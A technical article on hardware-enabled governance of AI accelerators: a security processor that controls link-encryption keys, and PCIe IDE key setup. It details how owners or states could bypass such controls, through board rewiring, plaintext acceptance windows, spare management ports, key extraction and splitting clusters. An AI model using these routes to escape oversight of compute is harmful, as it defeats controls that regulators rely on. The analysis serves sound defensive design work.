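# Encrypting AI accelerator links with keys held by an external security processor

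## Accelerators, their links and the processor placed between them

An AI accelerator is a chip that does most of the arithmetic in training and running AI models. Most accelerators in use are graphics processing units (GPUs) designed by NVIDIA. Google designs its own, called tensor processing units (TPUs). A host, which is an ordinary processor (CPU) with its memory, loads work onto the accelerator and collects the results. Training a large model takes thousands of accelerators that keep exchanging intermediate results. All this traffic crosses wires between chips, and anyone who can tap the wires can read or change it unless it is protected. Link encryption protects the traffic by having the sending chip encrypt and authenticate the data and the receiving chip decrypt and check it.

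Companies encrypt links to keep data secret, mostly as part of confidential computing, which shields a workload from the operator of the machine it runs on. Some researchers in AI governance want to use link encryption to help control how accelerators are used. They would place a security processor, a separate and fairly simple chip, between each accelerator and everything it communicates with. This chip would enforce rules on the accelerator's use, such as a limit on the computation used for one model, or certify compliance with them. To prevent an owner from wiring around the chip, the accelerator would work only over encrypted links whose keys the security processor controls. Nobody has publicly deployed a complete system of this kind. NVIDIA sells accelerators that can encrypt traffic to the host, but much of the rest exists only in proposals and partial prototypes.

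### The board and its links

Five parts of a server with NVIDIA's H100 accelerators matter here. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) sits in the same package as the accelerator chip and holds the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. PCI Express (PCIe), the standard connection for plugging devices into a computer, connects the accelerator to the host and onward to the wider network. NVLink, NVIDIA's faster connection, links it to other accelerators. A network interface controller, or network card, carries traffic to accelerators in other machines. A baseboard management controller lets staff monitor the hardware over a separate network. The rates below come from *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025).

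| Connection | Where it leads | Approximate rate |
|---|---|---|
| On-package memory (HBM) | The accelerator's own working data | 3,000 GB/s |
| NVLink | Other GPUs | 900 GB/s |
| PCIe | The host, and through it the network | 128 GB/s |
| Network card | Accelerators in other machines | up to 100 GB/s (800 Gb/s) |
| Management controller | Monitoring and control | off the main data path |

The network card in the table is newer than the H100. Accelerators released after the H100 move more data and sit closer together. NVIDIA's GB200 board holds two GPUs, a CPU and two network cards, and each tray holds two boards. An NVL72 rack holds 72 GPUs, with NVLink switches in separate trays so that every GPU can reach every other at high speed. Optical cables run from the network cards to other racks.

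These rates limit where an inspecting chip can sit. Between the accelerator and its memory, it would have to pass about 23 times as much data as PCIe carries, and any delay it added would slow the busiest route in the machine. The network card is much easier to reach, since a data centre can swap in a card from another maker, as Amazon does in its NVL72 systems. But the card handles only data leaving for other machines, and the 72 GPUs in a rack can do a great deal of joint work over NVLink without sending any data through the card. A card can also read the accelerator's memory directly over PCIe, though Petrie and Aarne note that a sophisticated attacker might be able to fake what it reads.

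### Why use a separate chip

The main argument for a separate processor is that parties who distrust the accelerator's maker could inspect it more easily. An H100 has 80 billion transistors and a proprietary design, so a government that distrusts NVIDIA or the United States has no practical way to check that the chip contains no hidden functions. A dedicated processor can be smaller, simpler and slower, and its makers can publish the whole design without revealing trade secrets.

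Publishing the design does not prove that the factory followed it. Petrie and Aarne suggest comparing the published design with physical scans of randomly chosen chips. Another option is to run the rules on field-programmable gate arrays, which users configure after manufacture. These chips have a regular structure, so irregularities may be easier to spot. A third is to buy processors from three manufacturers, run the same instructions on all of them and accept the majority result. Although the processor is described as small, Petrie and Aarne would like it to be able to double-check the work of one of the 192 computing units in a Blackwell GPU (the generation after the H100), which is much more than a typical security chip has to do.

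The alternative is to build the security processor into the accelerator chip. Signals that never leave the chip are much harder to tamper with, and nobody can divert accelerators from the supply chain before the processor is attached, but outsiders find the result harder to audit. In *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, an interim report that preceded the 2025 work, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024) chose the separate chip because it is easier to audit and because one design could serve several kinds of accelerator. The major drawback they identified is that someone who intercepts or tampers with the hardware could end up with an unrestricted accelerator. A footnote makes an exception for an accelerator cryptographically paired with a particular security processor so that it cannot operate without it.

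### From the 2024 memo to the interlock design

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEG, began as a concept of David "davidad" Dalrymple of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government research funder. The proposal pairs a security processor, which later versions call the guarantee processor, with a tamper-resistant casing. The memo *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (August 2024) introduced the "accelerator interlock", which would require instructions to pass through the security processor before the accelerator could load them. The memo presents the interlock as one of several ways to give the security processor information about what the accelerator is about to do, alongside performance counters and a secure clock. It also required that any technically viable way around the check, including highly sophisticated physical tampering,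 leave the device permanently inoperable.

In the interim report of the same month, the interlock would also stop the accelerator from executing any instruction that the security processor had not marked as permitted. The report described encrypted communication between devices as a separate component, meant to protect model weights and coordinate rules across many accelerators.

The 2025 design combines these two ideas. Petrie and Aarne use "interlock" for any flexHEG component that sits on the accelerator's data path, and in the full version all data and instructions reach the accelerator through it. The guarantee processor also controls the key exchange that opens an encrypted channel between machines, so it can identify which accelerators have joined a cluster. This matters because a single accelerator viewed alone may appear to be doing only standard matrix multiplication, whatever the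 larger job is. The interlock's designers can also treat the accelerator as a black box, so they need to know little about its internals and can adapt the interlock to a new model with less help from the manufacturer.

Petrie and Aarne list four places for an interlock: on the accelerator die, on a small chip beside it, in the high-bandwidth memory, or in a separate component that works as a network relay or switch. Ideally, the guarantee processor would directly control the encryption hardware without implementing the whole high-speed path itself. They also describe an easier version in which the interlock only reads a buffer of passing data and leaves encryption to other hardware. That version could still observe traffic, but by itself it would not give the guarantee processor the control over keys needed to defend against rewiring.

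The security standard became less strict as the proposal developed. Dalrymple originally envisioned devices that would enforce agreed rules automatically, have no software bugs and be impervious to tampering, without any authority needing to know where they were. In the companion overview, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) judged key parts of this vision technically and politically infeasible, at least for early versions, and accepted that occasional physical inspections would probably be necessary. The working test in the technical report is whether most actors would lose more than they gain by breaking the rules.

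It is harder to establish how much of this exists. The memo expressed hope for compelling prototypes by the end of 2025. The interim report mentioned a proof of concept under way, made of off-the-shelf parts for less than $5,000 a unit and never meant to satisfy all the security requirements. The prototype that Petrie and Aarne cite in April 2025 measures an accelerator's power consumption at high resolution from outside, so it is not an interlock. Money has gone to hardware groups. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEGs)* (2024) lists about $4.1 million in recommended grants, including $1.2 million for Amodo Design, $1.3 million for two projects at Earendil and $461,000 for TamperSec, with most of the remainder going to universities. For comparison, Petrie and Aarne put the cost of a serious outside effort at $10 million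 to $100 million.

In the most recent outside assessment, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) sorted twenty governance mechanisms by readiness and put flexHEG in the class "requires R&D", for ideas that are technically plausible but lack working prototypes. Ansari also pointed out that the published literature had not addressed how much passing all of a chip's traffic through a guarantee processor would reduce performance.

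### Keys, nonces and signatures

In symmetric encryption, both ends of a link hold the same secret key. This is fast and suits bulk data, but the two ends must first agree on a key without anyone else learning it. Public-key cryptography solves this with a pair of keys, a private key that the owner keeps secret and a public key that the owner shares. Anyone can use the public key to encrypt a message that only the owner can read, and the owner can use the private key to sign a message so that anyone can check where it came from. Public-key operations are slow, so practical systems use them to set up a symmetric key and then encrypt the data with that key.

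The symmetric method in the flexHEG design is AES-GCM, a common form of authenticated encryption, which means that it both hides the data and exposes any alteration. The sender needs a key and a nonce, a number that must be new for every message under that key. From these two the AES cipher generates a stream of random-looking bits, and the sender combines the stream with the message:

ciphertext = message ⊕ keystream(key, nonce)

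Here ⊕ gives 1 if two bits differ and 0 otherwise. The receiver generates the same keystream and applies ⊕ again to recover the message. The sender also attaches a tag, a short value that depends on the key, the nonce and the whole ciphertext. The receiver recomputes the tag and discards the message if the two tags differ. Since the keystream does not depend on the message, hardware can prepare it in advance and encrypt with almost no delay.

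A repeated nonce ruins this. Two messages with the same key and nonce get the same keystream, and an eavesdropper who combines the two ciphertexts cancels it out:

ciphertext₁ ⊕ ciphertext₂ = message₁ ⊕ message₂

If the eavesdropper knows or can guess one message, they can work out the other. A single repeat can also expose the separate value from which GCM computes its tags, and the attacker may then be able to forge messages that the receiver accepts. Petrie and Aarne warn that a repeat could let an attacker infer the secret key, but this applies only to the value behind the tags, and the AES key stays hidden.

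Petrie and Aarne also estimate how much of an H100's computing power encryption would use. They assume 75 operations per byte and a peak of 1.98 × 10¹⁵ eight-bit operations per second. Encrypting NVLink would then take 900 × 10⁹ × 75 / (1.98 × 10¹⁵), or roughly 3% of the chip's computing power. PCIe would take about 0.5% and HBM about 11%. These are order-of-magnitude figures, and dedicated circuits might do better, but they suggest that the overhead of encrypting the outer links is acceptable.

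All such designs use two kinds of key. A session key is a temporary symmetric key that encrypts traffic on a link until the devices replace it. An identity key is a long-lived private key that a chip holds to prove which device it is. Petrie and Aarne's procedure for forming a cluster uses long-lived key pairs to deliver session keys. The operator first declares which devices will communicate. Each guarantee processor looks up the public keys of its intended recipients, either in a local table or by asking an outside authority for approval. It then generates a random session key, encrypts a copy for each approved recipient and sends the copies. The recipients decrypt the key and load it into their encryption hardware. Each sender uses one session key for all its recipients, because AI workloads often send the same data to many places. An attacker who compromises one recipient can therefore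 read what its senders transmit and impersonate those senders.

An identity key is only as secure as the hardware that guards it. A root of trust is the part of a device that everything else relies on and that nothing else in the device can check, usually a key and a little start-up code that the manufacturer fixes in the silicon. Ansari describes how NVIDIA fuses keys into each H100 GPU at manufacture, and how the chip checks at start-up that its firmware (the low-level software that runs the device) carries a valid signature. The GPU can then produce an attestation, a signed statement about its identity, firmware and configuration, for a protected environment on the CPU to verify. A valid attestation shows that the firmware is the version its maker signed, but not whether that version has flaws.

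### Covert and overt adversaries

How strong these protections must be depends on the attacker. Petrie and Aarne distinguish covert adversaries, who will cheat only if they can avoid detection, from overt ones, who no longer care whether they are detected.

A company under domestic regulation is the typical covert adversary. It keeps its accelerators in its own building, but it can involve only a few trusted people because any employee might become a whistleblower, and it can tamper with only as many devices as it could plausibly report lost. Such schemes are still possible. Petrie and Aarne recall the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which dozens of employees worked on modifications that let cars pass tests they should have failed. A state that plans to cheat secretly on a treaty it has signed is also a covert adversary, but it has far greater resources. It might have hundreds of specialists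 and might even help design the hardware meant to constrain it.

The overt adversary is a state that openly abandons its commitments. It might put thousands of experts to work on finding a flaw and then apply the result to every accelerator it owns. Inspections can help against a covert owner, for example by finding new cabling in a rack, but they no longer help once a state defects openly, so the hardware must then provide all the protection. A state escaping a licensing scheme may need to break thousands or millions of devices, whereas a thief who wants a model's weights may need to break only one, so the cost of breaking each device also matters.

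### The secure enclosure

A secure enclosure is a casing around the hardware that reveals physical tampering or responds to it. Tamper-evident enclosures reveal tampering through measures such as seals and cameras, and they can be enough against covert adversaries as long as someone inspects them. Tamper-responsive enclosures typically have a fine conductive mesh in their walls, sensors that track the mesh's electrical properties, and a battery that keeps the sensors running when the power is off. When the mesh breaks, the device erases its keys and may also permanently disable the accelerator. Petrie and Aarne consider tamper-responsive enclosures necessary against an overt adversary.

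The boundary can enclose anything from a single chip to an entire data centre. Larger enclosures are quicker to design, but one breach exposes many accelerators, and someone has to open the enclosure when parts fail, which happens often. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,000 H100s, it recorded 466 interruptions in 54 days and traced 78% of the unexpected ones to confirmed hardware problems. Heat is another difficulty, since a single Blackwell GPU can give off 1,200 watts.

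IBM and Private Machines already sell sealed security modules with the highest rating under the American FIPS 140 standard. Researchers broke an older IBM model, but nobody has publicly broken the current ones. None of these modules was built for an accelerator. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) lists protection against well-resourced attackers, possibly including states, among the field's open challenges. In August 2024 the interim report by Petrie and colleagues called it unclear whether a state could defeat the best enclosures. By April 2025 Petrie and Aarne thought states probably could, but found it difficult to estimate how much defeating each additional device would cost them.

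## Why encryption might make rewiring useless

A security processor between an accelerator and its host can enforce rules only on traffic that passes through it. An owner who wants an unrestricted accelerator can therefore leave the processor intact and use a board-level bypass, which means moving, replacing or re-routing physical connections so that the accelerator exchanges data with a host or another accelerator by a route that avoids the processor. *Confidential Computing with Heterogeneous Devices at Cloud-Scale* (Dhar, Sridhara and colleagues, 2024) presents a design that protects cloud accelerators with a separate security controller, and notes that anyone with physical access could bypass it by connecting the accelerators directly to each other.

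### How hard it is to rewire a board

How hard the rewiring is depends mostly on how the accelerator is mounted. If it is a card in a PCIe slot and the processor sits on the other side of that slot, the owner can move the card to a different slot. If both chips share a board, the owner has to alter the board's connections or move the accelerator to a new board. Chips of this kind connect through a grid of solder balls on their underside. Removing and reattaching such a chip takes expert skill, precise alignment and equipment such as rework stations and microscopes, according to Tom's Hardware's *Dead RTX 5090 with a cracked PCB gets urgent surgery*, and a small mistake can ruin the chip or the board.

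Companies already do delicate work on large numbers of these boards. BNN Bloomberg's *In China, repair demand for banned Nvidia AI chipsets booms* (2025) describes about a dozen firms that repair accelerators covered by the American export ban, mainly H100s and the older A100s. One firm in Shenzhen repairs up to 500 AI chips a month and charges 10,000 to 20,000 yuan ($1,400 to $2,800) for each. Another repairs up to 200 a month for about a tenth of the original price. The firms generally diagnose and repair faults in circuit boards and GPU memory. The larger firm has a test room for 256 servers to check repairs under conditions like those in a customer's data centre.

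Some workshops move chips to new boards. In Tom's Hardware's *$142 upgrade kit and spare modules*, a technician transfers the GPU of an RTX 4090 gaming card to a ready-made board with twice the memory, then loads leaked, modified firmware to run it. TechRadar's *Watch how Chinese are converting thousands of GeForce RTX 5090 cards* describes a manufacturer that moves the chips of a newer gaming card to custom boards that fit server racks, apparently on a large scale. A workshop has to design such a board only once, so the effort per accelerator falls as it converts more cards.

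*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* gives more than 100,000 H100s as a typical scale for training frontier models. A dozen firms that each reworked 500 a month would need about 17 months to rework 100,000, and a state could presumably hire or train more. This estimate is rough at best, because none of these firms had to defeat a security processor and a board with NVLink connections is probably harder to copy than a gaming card. Still, the repair trade suggests that the need for soldering skill alone would not delay a determined owner for long.

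One response is to make the route physically unavoidable, as a secure enclosure does from the outside. *An Interposer-Based Root of Trust* (Nabeel, Ashraf and colleagues, 2019) does this with an interposer, a piece of silicon that sits beneath several smaller chips and carries the wiring between them. All communication between the chips runs through monitors in the interposer, which block any request that no rule permits. In the paper's simulated system of 64 small processor cores, an untrustworthy chip could not endanger the rest, because it had no other wires to use. The design is meant to stop a malicious chip or program, however, not an owner who removes the chips and mounts them on a different interposer.

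Encryption leaves the wires exposed but is meant to make rewiring them useless. An accelerator rewired to bypass the security processor would be undamaged but idle. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* is stricter and requires that a bypass leave the device permanently inoperable. Idling the accelerator is reversible, which matters if a technician disconnects the processor by mistake.

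### Where the encryption ends

What an owner gains by rewiring depends on which chips hold the keys. Designers have three basic arrangements to choose from:

- **Plaintext delivery.** The security processor ends the encryption. It decrypts what the host sends and passes plaintext to the accelerator over a short last link.
- **Re-encryption.** The accelerator ends the encryption. The processor decrypts the host's data, inspects it and encrypts it again for the accelerator.
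- **Keys only.** The processor gives the host and the accelerator a shared key and stays off the data path.

| Arrangement | Owner rewires before a session | Owner rewires during a session |
|---|---|---|
| Plaintext delivery | The accelerator works for any host | The last link exposes current data, and the accelerator works for any host after a restart |
| Re-encryption | The accelerator has no key and stays idle | The accelerator rejects whatever arrives by the new route |
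| Keys only | The accelerator has no key and stays idle | Approved devices keep working, but the processor cannot inspect their traffic |

The entries for "re-encryption" and "keys only" assume that the accelerator does no useful work without a valid key. With plaintext delivery, the accelerator takes no part in the encryption, so encryption cannot stop it from working for someone else. Encryption still protects the data from anyone who taps the wires between the host and the processor, but an owner who wants to bypass the processor is usually not trying to steal that data.

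The interlock that Petrie and Aarne describe mostly delivers plaintext to the accelerator, since it encrypts data as it leaves the secure enclosure. That encryption would not stop someone who got into the enclosure from connecting the accelerator to another host and using it.

### ccAI, a controller with a plaintext last link

In *ccAI*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2025) built a working system of this type to bring confidential computing to the older accelerators that most clouds still use. Their controller, a field-programmable gate array, plugs into the server's PCIe port, and the accelerator sits behind it on an internal PCIe bus. Software in a protected virtual machine on the host encrypts the work before sending it.

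The controller reads every PCIe packet's type, sender and destination from its header, then looks up how to handle the packet in two tables of rules. It blocks packets from unauthorised senders. It decrypts packets that carry sensitive data and checks them for alteration. It also checks commands and other non-sensitive material for alteration, but doesn't decrypt them, and it lets routine signals such as interrupts straight through. The accelerator receives plaintext packets, so it needs no modification.

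The prototype ran with five accelerators: NVIDIA's A100, T4 and RTX 4090-series gaming card, Tenstorrent's N150d and Enflame's S60. It needed no changes to their drivers or to users' applications. Wang and colleagues left the last link in plaintext because most accelerators, including the A100, have no built-in circuits for decrypting traffic. The software that moves data to them is also mostly closed, so outsiders would struggle to add encryption.

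The controller slowed the model only slightly. On an A100 running Llama-2-7B, a language model with seven billion parameters, it added between 0.05% and 5.67% to the time for a complete answer, and throughput fell by similar amounts. In one test, the wait for the first piece of the answer grew by 6.13%. The slowdown increased with load, from 1.5% for 12 questions at once to 5.2% for 24. It was this small largely because the controller grouped small transfers and used faster encryption, which cut the time for a complete answer by almost 90% compared with an unoptimised version.

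Dhar and colleagues found average overheads of 1.5% to 5% with a controller that serves a whole rack. Their chip design would occupy 0.46 square millimetres on an older manufacturing process, and they calculate that one controller could support up to 2,236 AI accelerators running an image-analysis model.

These results partly fill the gap on performance that Ansari pointed out, but they cover only the easier part of the problem. Each ccAI controller served one accelerator, the tests only ran inference on trained models, and all traffic went over PCIe. The prototype does not support accelerators in NVIDIA's SXM format, which uses a different connector. Training across many accelerators sends far more data over NVLink, and the ccAI measurements give little idea of how much inspecting that traffic would reduce performance.

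For the last link, ccAI relies on a sealed chassis. Pressure and temperature sensors monitor the controller, the accelerator and the bus between them. The controller's root of trust reads the sensors periodically and includes their state in its attestation. This suits a cloud customer, who can check the attestation and withhold data if someone has opened the chassis. But a company that owns the accelerator and wants to escape a rule does not need to convince a customer. It can take the A100 out of the chassis and use it like any other, because ccAI has not changed the chip.

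Dhar and colleagues also put their controller and the unprotected accelerators in a container that detects tampering, and a breach triggers a reset. The reset prevents a data leak, but the accelerators still work afterward.

Research on protecting accelerators shows the same difference in purpose. *SoK* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) surveys 51 designs, including ccAI and the one by Dhar and colleagues. It defines the goal as securing a workload and the environment it runs in, which differs from keeping the hardware's owner from using it. Even by that standard, many of the designs lack memory encryption and cannot withstand physical attacks, and few are in wide use. Proposals for governing accelerators can borrow the controllers from this work, but they need stronger protection against physical bypass.

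### Giving the accelerator a key

Re-encryption provides such an answer by using two separate keys:

host → processor: data encrypted under K₁

processor → accelerator: data encrypted under K₂

The host holds K₁, the accelerator holds K₂, and only the processor holds both. If the owner rewires the board before a session starts, the new host can send messages, but it has no K₂ and cannot get one without the processor. If the owner instead sends the host's ciphertext straight to the accelerator during a session, the accelerator checks the tag with K₂, finds a mismatch and discards the message. With a 16-byte tag like ccAI's, the chance of a random message passing this check is less than one in 10³⁰. Replaying earlier traffic also fails, provided that the accelerator counts messages and rejects repeats.

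Authenticated encryption attaches a tag to each message, which lets the accelerator reject unapproved commands, and it hides the accelerator's results from an unapproved host. The tags probably matter more against an owner, who may already know the data but cannot make the accelerator act on it without valid tags. Encryption without authentication would be a poor defence, because an accelerator might accept altered commands.

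K₁ and K₂ need to be different. If they were equal, the host's ciphertext would be valid at the accelerator by any route, so the owner could avoid inspection by rewiring after the session started. Using different keys does add work, because the processor has to encrypt the data again after inspecting it. With equal keys, it could decrypt a copy for inspection and forward the original ciphertext.

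Proper re-encryption is expensive. Using the estimate of 75 operations per byte from Petrie and Aarne, decrypting and re-encrypting all of an H100's NVLink traffic would take

2 × 75 × 900 × 10⁹ = 1.35 × 10¹⁴ operations per second,

or about 7% of the H100's own peak. PCIe traffic would take about 1%. Dedicated circuits could do this more efficiently, but they would still have to handle the full data rate, and the processor would become harder to keep small and simple. It would also see everything in plaintext, so an attacker who compromised it could steal a model's weights.

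The keys-only arrangement avoids these drawbacks. Dhar and colleagues took a step towards it by letting devices that can encrypt for themselves communicate directly, so the controller handles traffic only for those that cannot. They rejected routing all traffic through one controller because it would be a single point of failure and hard to scale. But the devices that encrypt for themselves can agree on keys by checking each other's attestations, so the controller has less authority over their links than a governance scheme would need.

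A security processor that only issues keys can stop a session from starting, but once it has issued them, the two ends can exchange ciphertext by any route. If the processor also kept a copy of the key to inspect the traffic, the owner could route the traffic past it, and the accelerator would not detect the change. The processor could then no longer inspect the traffic, but it would still control which devices can join, since a device needs the key to do so.

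Authorisation alone could support some useful rules. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* proposes encrypted connections as a way to verify which accelerators form a cluster and, if regulations require it, to limit their number. If the keys also expire, the processor can put a ceiling on the computation. A thousand H100s authorised for 24 hours can perform at most about 1.7 × 10²³ eight-bit operations:

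1,000 × 1.98 × 10¹⁵ × 86,400 ≈ 1.7 × 10²³

The processor could not detect whether those operations trained one model, many models, or none. Enforcing rules about the content of the work requires inspecting it, which a processor that only holds keys cannot guarantee.

The arrangements also differ in what happens if the owner copies a key from the host. Under re-encryption, a stolen K₁ lets another machine pose as the host, but its traffic still has to go through the processor. Under keys only, the host holds the same key as the accelerator, so a copy lets another machine take over the connection without the processor's approval. A keys-only scheme therefore needs hosts that can store keys without their operators being able to read them, which confidential computing tries to provide.

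### Five conditions

If an owner can connect any wire to any other, encryption makes rewiring useless only if all of the following are true:

1. The accelerator refuses plaintext and does no useful work over an unencrypted link.
2. The accelerator accepts keys only from a genuine security processor.
3. No other interface on the accelerator is sufficient for useful work.
4. The encryption holds along the whole path between approved devices.
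5. Nobody can extract the keys, and the keys lapse if someone removes the processor.

If an owner connects an accelerator to an unapproved host, the accelerator refuses any plaintext the host sends and rejects any key the host creates, because no genuine processor issued it. The host cannot reuse a key from an approved session either, since it cannot extract one and old keys stop working. Switching to another connector or tapping the link between two approved devices also fails, because the data is encrypted along the whole path. The owner can therefore use the accelerator only in sessions that the processor has authorised. Whether the processor can also inspect those sessions depends on whether it re-encrypts the traffic or only issues keys.

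If an accelerator accepts plaintext, meeting the other conditions doesn't help, because the owner can ignore the encrypted link and use the accelerator like the A100 outside its ccAI chassis. An encryption mode that the owner can switch off has the same problem, so the accelerator's own firmware or circuits have to refuse plaintext.

An accelerator that requires encryption but accepts keys from any source will work just as well with an unapproved host, because the owner can supply the keys. In existing confidential computing, the accelerator usually proves its identity to the host. A governance scheme also needs the security processor to prove its identity to the accelerator in a way that a counterfeit could not.

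**Other interfaces.** How fast a spare interface has to be depends on the job. Imagine a management port that carries one megabyte per second and can write to the accelerator's memory. It would be hopeless for training across many accelerators, which exchange hundreds of gigabytes per second. But it could load a model with 70 billion parameters, stored at one byte each, in

70 × 10⁹ / 10⁶ = 70,000 seconds,

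or about 19 hours. After that, questions and answers are only a few kilobytes of text. If the port could also start programs on the accelerator, the owner could run the model without ever using the encrypted link. A restriction on training might survive such a port where a restriction on running models would not.

Encryption may not prevent rewiring unless it covers the whole path between accelerators. NVIDIA's Protected PCIe mode, for servers with several GPUs, leaves the NVLink traffic between GPUs unencrypted. A reply in the NVIDIA Developer Forums thread *Security issues in Protected PCIe mode* confirms that a physical attack could compromise this traffic, but adds that equipment for decoding NVLink may be hard to obtain. That difficulty might deter a thief, but it is weak protection against a state with its own engineers. In a governance scheme, a gap like this could let an owner link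 accelerators into clusters that the security processor never approved. A switch that decrypts data in transit creates a similar gap unless it is as well protected as the accelerators.

According to VentureBeat, the Vera Rubin NVL72, which NVIDIA announced in January 2026, encrypts every bus across its 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs, as well as the entire NVLink fabric. Encrypting every link would satisfy the condition about the path, but a governance scheme would still need an outside processor to control the keys.

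**Extraction and expiry.** An owner who extracts a key can take the processor's place. A session key opens only one session, but the processor's identity key could let the owner issue new session keys indefinitely. Expiry matters most in the keys-only arrangement, because an owner could get approval for a harmless job, remove the processor and keep the session running for months if it never expired. Under re-encryption, removing the processor cuts off the traffic at once, because no other device can translate between K₁ and K₂.

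Most of these conditions apply to the accelerator, which weakens the original case for a separate processor. Delivering plaintext works with unmodified accelerators, but leaves only the enclosure to prevent bypass. Giving the accelerator a key reduces the dependence on the enclosure, but parties who distrust the accelerator's maker then have to trust that the chip refuses plaintext, checks the source of its keys and has no usable way around either rule. They don't have to trust the entire chip, though these properties may not be easy to verify.

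Even if all five conditions hold, an authorised host can misuse what it legitimately receives. It needs the results in readable form, and if those include a model's weights, it can copy them to accelerators outside the scheme. If the processor approves several small clusters separately, their hosts can evade a limit on cluster size by exchanging intermediate results over an ordinary network and training one model together, though more slowly. A host could also describe a forbidden job as a permitted one. Inspection might detect this, but Dhar and colleagues caution that a controller has no information about what an accelerator is executing, and that watching the data on the bus is not enough to establish how the device is configured.

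## How PCIe encryption works and who holds its keys

The five conditions are easiest to test on PCIe, because its encryption follows an industry standard. The PCI Special Interest Group (PCI-SIG), which maintains PCIe, added Integrity and Data Encryption (IDE) as an amendment to version 5.0 and included it in version 6.0. A companion protocol, TDISP, lets a protected virtual machine check, lock and use a device over the encrypted link. Synopsys' *TEE Device Interface Secure Protocol (TDISP) for PCIe and CXL* describes IDE as a defence against people who attach bus analysers, insert their own cards into the connection or take over PCIe switches. An owner who wants to rewire a board has the same physical access as these attackers.

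### One write from host to accelerator

When the host writes a command into the accelerator's memory, the command leaves the CPU as a packet through a root port, the CPU's end of a PCIe connection. The packet's header contains its type, length and destination address, and its payload contains the command.

PCIe calls an encrypted connection between two ports a stream. Intel's *TDX Connect TEE-IO Device Guide* (2023) describes how the root port decides whether to encrypt a packet. The port looks first for a stream that matches the packet's address or destination device, then for a default stream, then for one that covers the whole link. If it finds none, it sends the packet in plaintext.

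If it finds a stream, the port adds a prefix to the packet. The prefix contains the stream's number, a bit that shows which of two sets of keys to use, and a "T bit" that marks packets from a protected virtual machine. The port then applies AES-GCM, with a counter supplying the nonce:

(ciphertext, tag) = AES-GCM(key, counter, header, payload)

Cadence, a maker of chip-design tools, explains that encryption hides only a packet's payload, but the tag protects the entire packet. An attacker who changes the destination address therefore invalidates the tag.

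The accelerator's port checks the tag with its own copy of the counter before passing the command on, so altered and replayed packets both fail the check.

This works only if packets arrive in the order the sender encrypted them, but PCIe lets some packets overtake others. In an Intel patent, *Securing platform link with encryption*, Harriman, Makaram and colleagues (2021) proposed giving each type of packet its own key and counter. IDE does this with three sub-streams: one mainly for writes, one for requests that need a reply, such as reads, and one for the replies. Requests and replies also carry a count of earlier writes, which should reveal whether someone has held back a write and let later traffic go first.

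When a check fails, the port discards the packet and everything after it on that stream. The stream enters an "insecure" state, and the part of the accelerator that relied on it stops handling protected data. The host may not detect the failure immediately, because PCIe writes get no reply. It usually detects it at its next read, which returns all 1s. TDISP has no error alert, because an attacker on the wires could block it.

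### Link streams and selective streams

A link stream connects two ports that are wired directly to each other. If a switch sits between the host and the accelerator, each side of the switch needs its own link stream, and the switch decrypts and re-encrypts everything (hop-by-hop encryption). A selective stream is encrypted end to end, so it can pass through switches that do not have the key.

| | Link stream | Selective stream |
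|---|---|---|
| Traffic it covers | All packets on one link | Packets that match its rules |
| What a wiretap can read | Headers | Headers, and all packets outside the stream |
| What a switch can read | Everything | Headers, and all packets outside the stream |

Headers stay readable because switches need them for routing, so an eavesdropper can see where data is going, how much is sent and when. PCIe 6.0 added an option to encrypt parts of the header, but the Intel hosts in the 2023 guide don't support it. They also send configuration requests, which set up and control devices, in plaintext outside the selective stream.

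Intel's *TDX Connect Architecture Specification* (2025) uses only selective streams for confidential computing, so that customers don't have to trust the switches. Any switch between the CPU and the GPU must still be able to pass IDE traffic, according to *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025).

The type of stream largely determines what a security processor can inspect. A processor that worked like a switch, with a link stream on each side, would decrypt and re-encrypt each packet, using K₁ on the host's side and K₂ on the accelerator's. If a selective stream passed through it, the processor could read only the headers, even if it had issued the keys, unless it also kept a copy of them. Intel CPUs already re-encrypt PCIe traffic when two devices exchange data through them, decrypting packets from the first device's stream and encrypting them again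 for the second.

### Setting up the keys

Four parties take part when an Intel server sets up an encrypted link for confidential computing.

| Role in the standard | Who plays it | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| TEE security manager (TSM) | The TDX module, trusted software on the CPU | Authenticates the accelerator, generates the keys and sends TDISP commands |
| Device security manager (DSM) | Part of the accelerator | Proves the accelerator's identity, loads the keys and enforces locks |
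| Hypervisor | The server operator's software for running virtual machines | Starts and stops the process and carries the messages |
| Protected virtual machine | The customer's software | Decides whether to accept the accelerator |

The TDX module and the accelerator first create a secure channel for management messages with SPDM, a protocol that hardware components use to authenticate each other and open a secure session. The hypervisor copies each message between the module and a mailbox on the accelerator. The module and the accelerator agree on a protocol version and algorithms, and the accelerator sends a certificate for its identity key.

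They then agree on a secret. The module picks a secret number *a* and sends A = aG, where G is a fixed public point on an elliptic curve. The accelerator picks *b* and sends B = bG. Both can now compute the same value:

aB = bA = abG

The hypervisor can read A and B but cannot feasibly compute abG from them. The accelerator also signs the exchange with its identity key, so the hypervisor cannot substitute its own value. Both sides derive the SPDM session keys from the shared secret, abG. Inside the session, the accelerator reports measurements, typically hashes of its firmware and configuration.

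The accelerator usually gets no such proof of who picked *a*. The standard allows mutual authentication, but Intel's host does not support it, and Intel tells device makers in its device guide not to request it.

The module can now set up the encrypted stream:

1. It generates random 256-bit keys for the three sub-streams in each direction, six in all.
2. It writes them into the root port's registers and sends them to the accelerator through the SPDM session.
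3. It tells both ports to use the new keys.
4. Software enables encryption on the accelerator and then on the root port.

After the fourth step, the accelerator's port still accepts plaintext until it receives its first encrypted packet. This is harmless in confidential computing, because the virtual machine sends no secrets before the link is ready. In a governance scheme, however, the accelerator would keep accepting plaintext for as long as its new host sent no encrypted packets.

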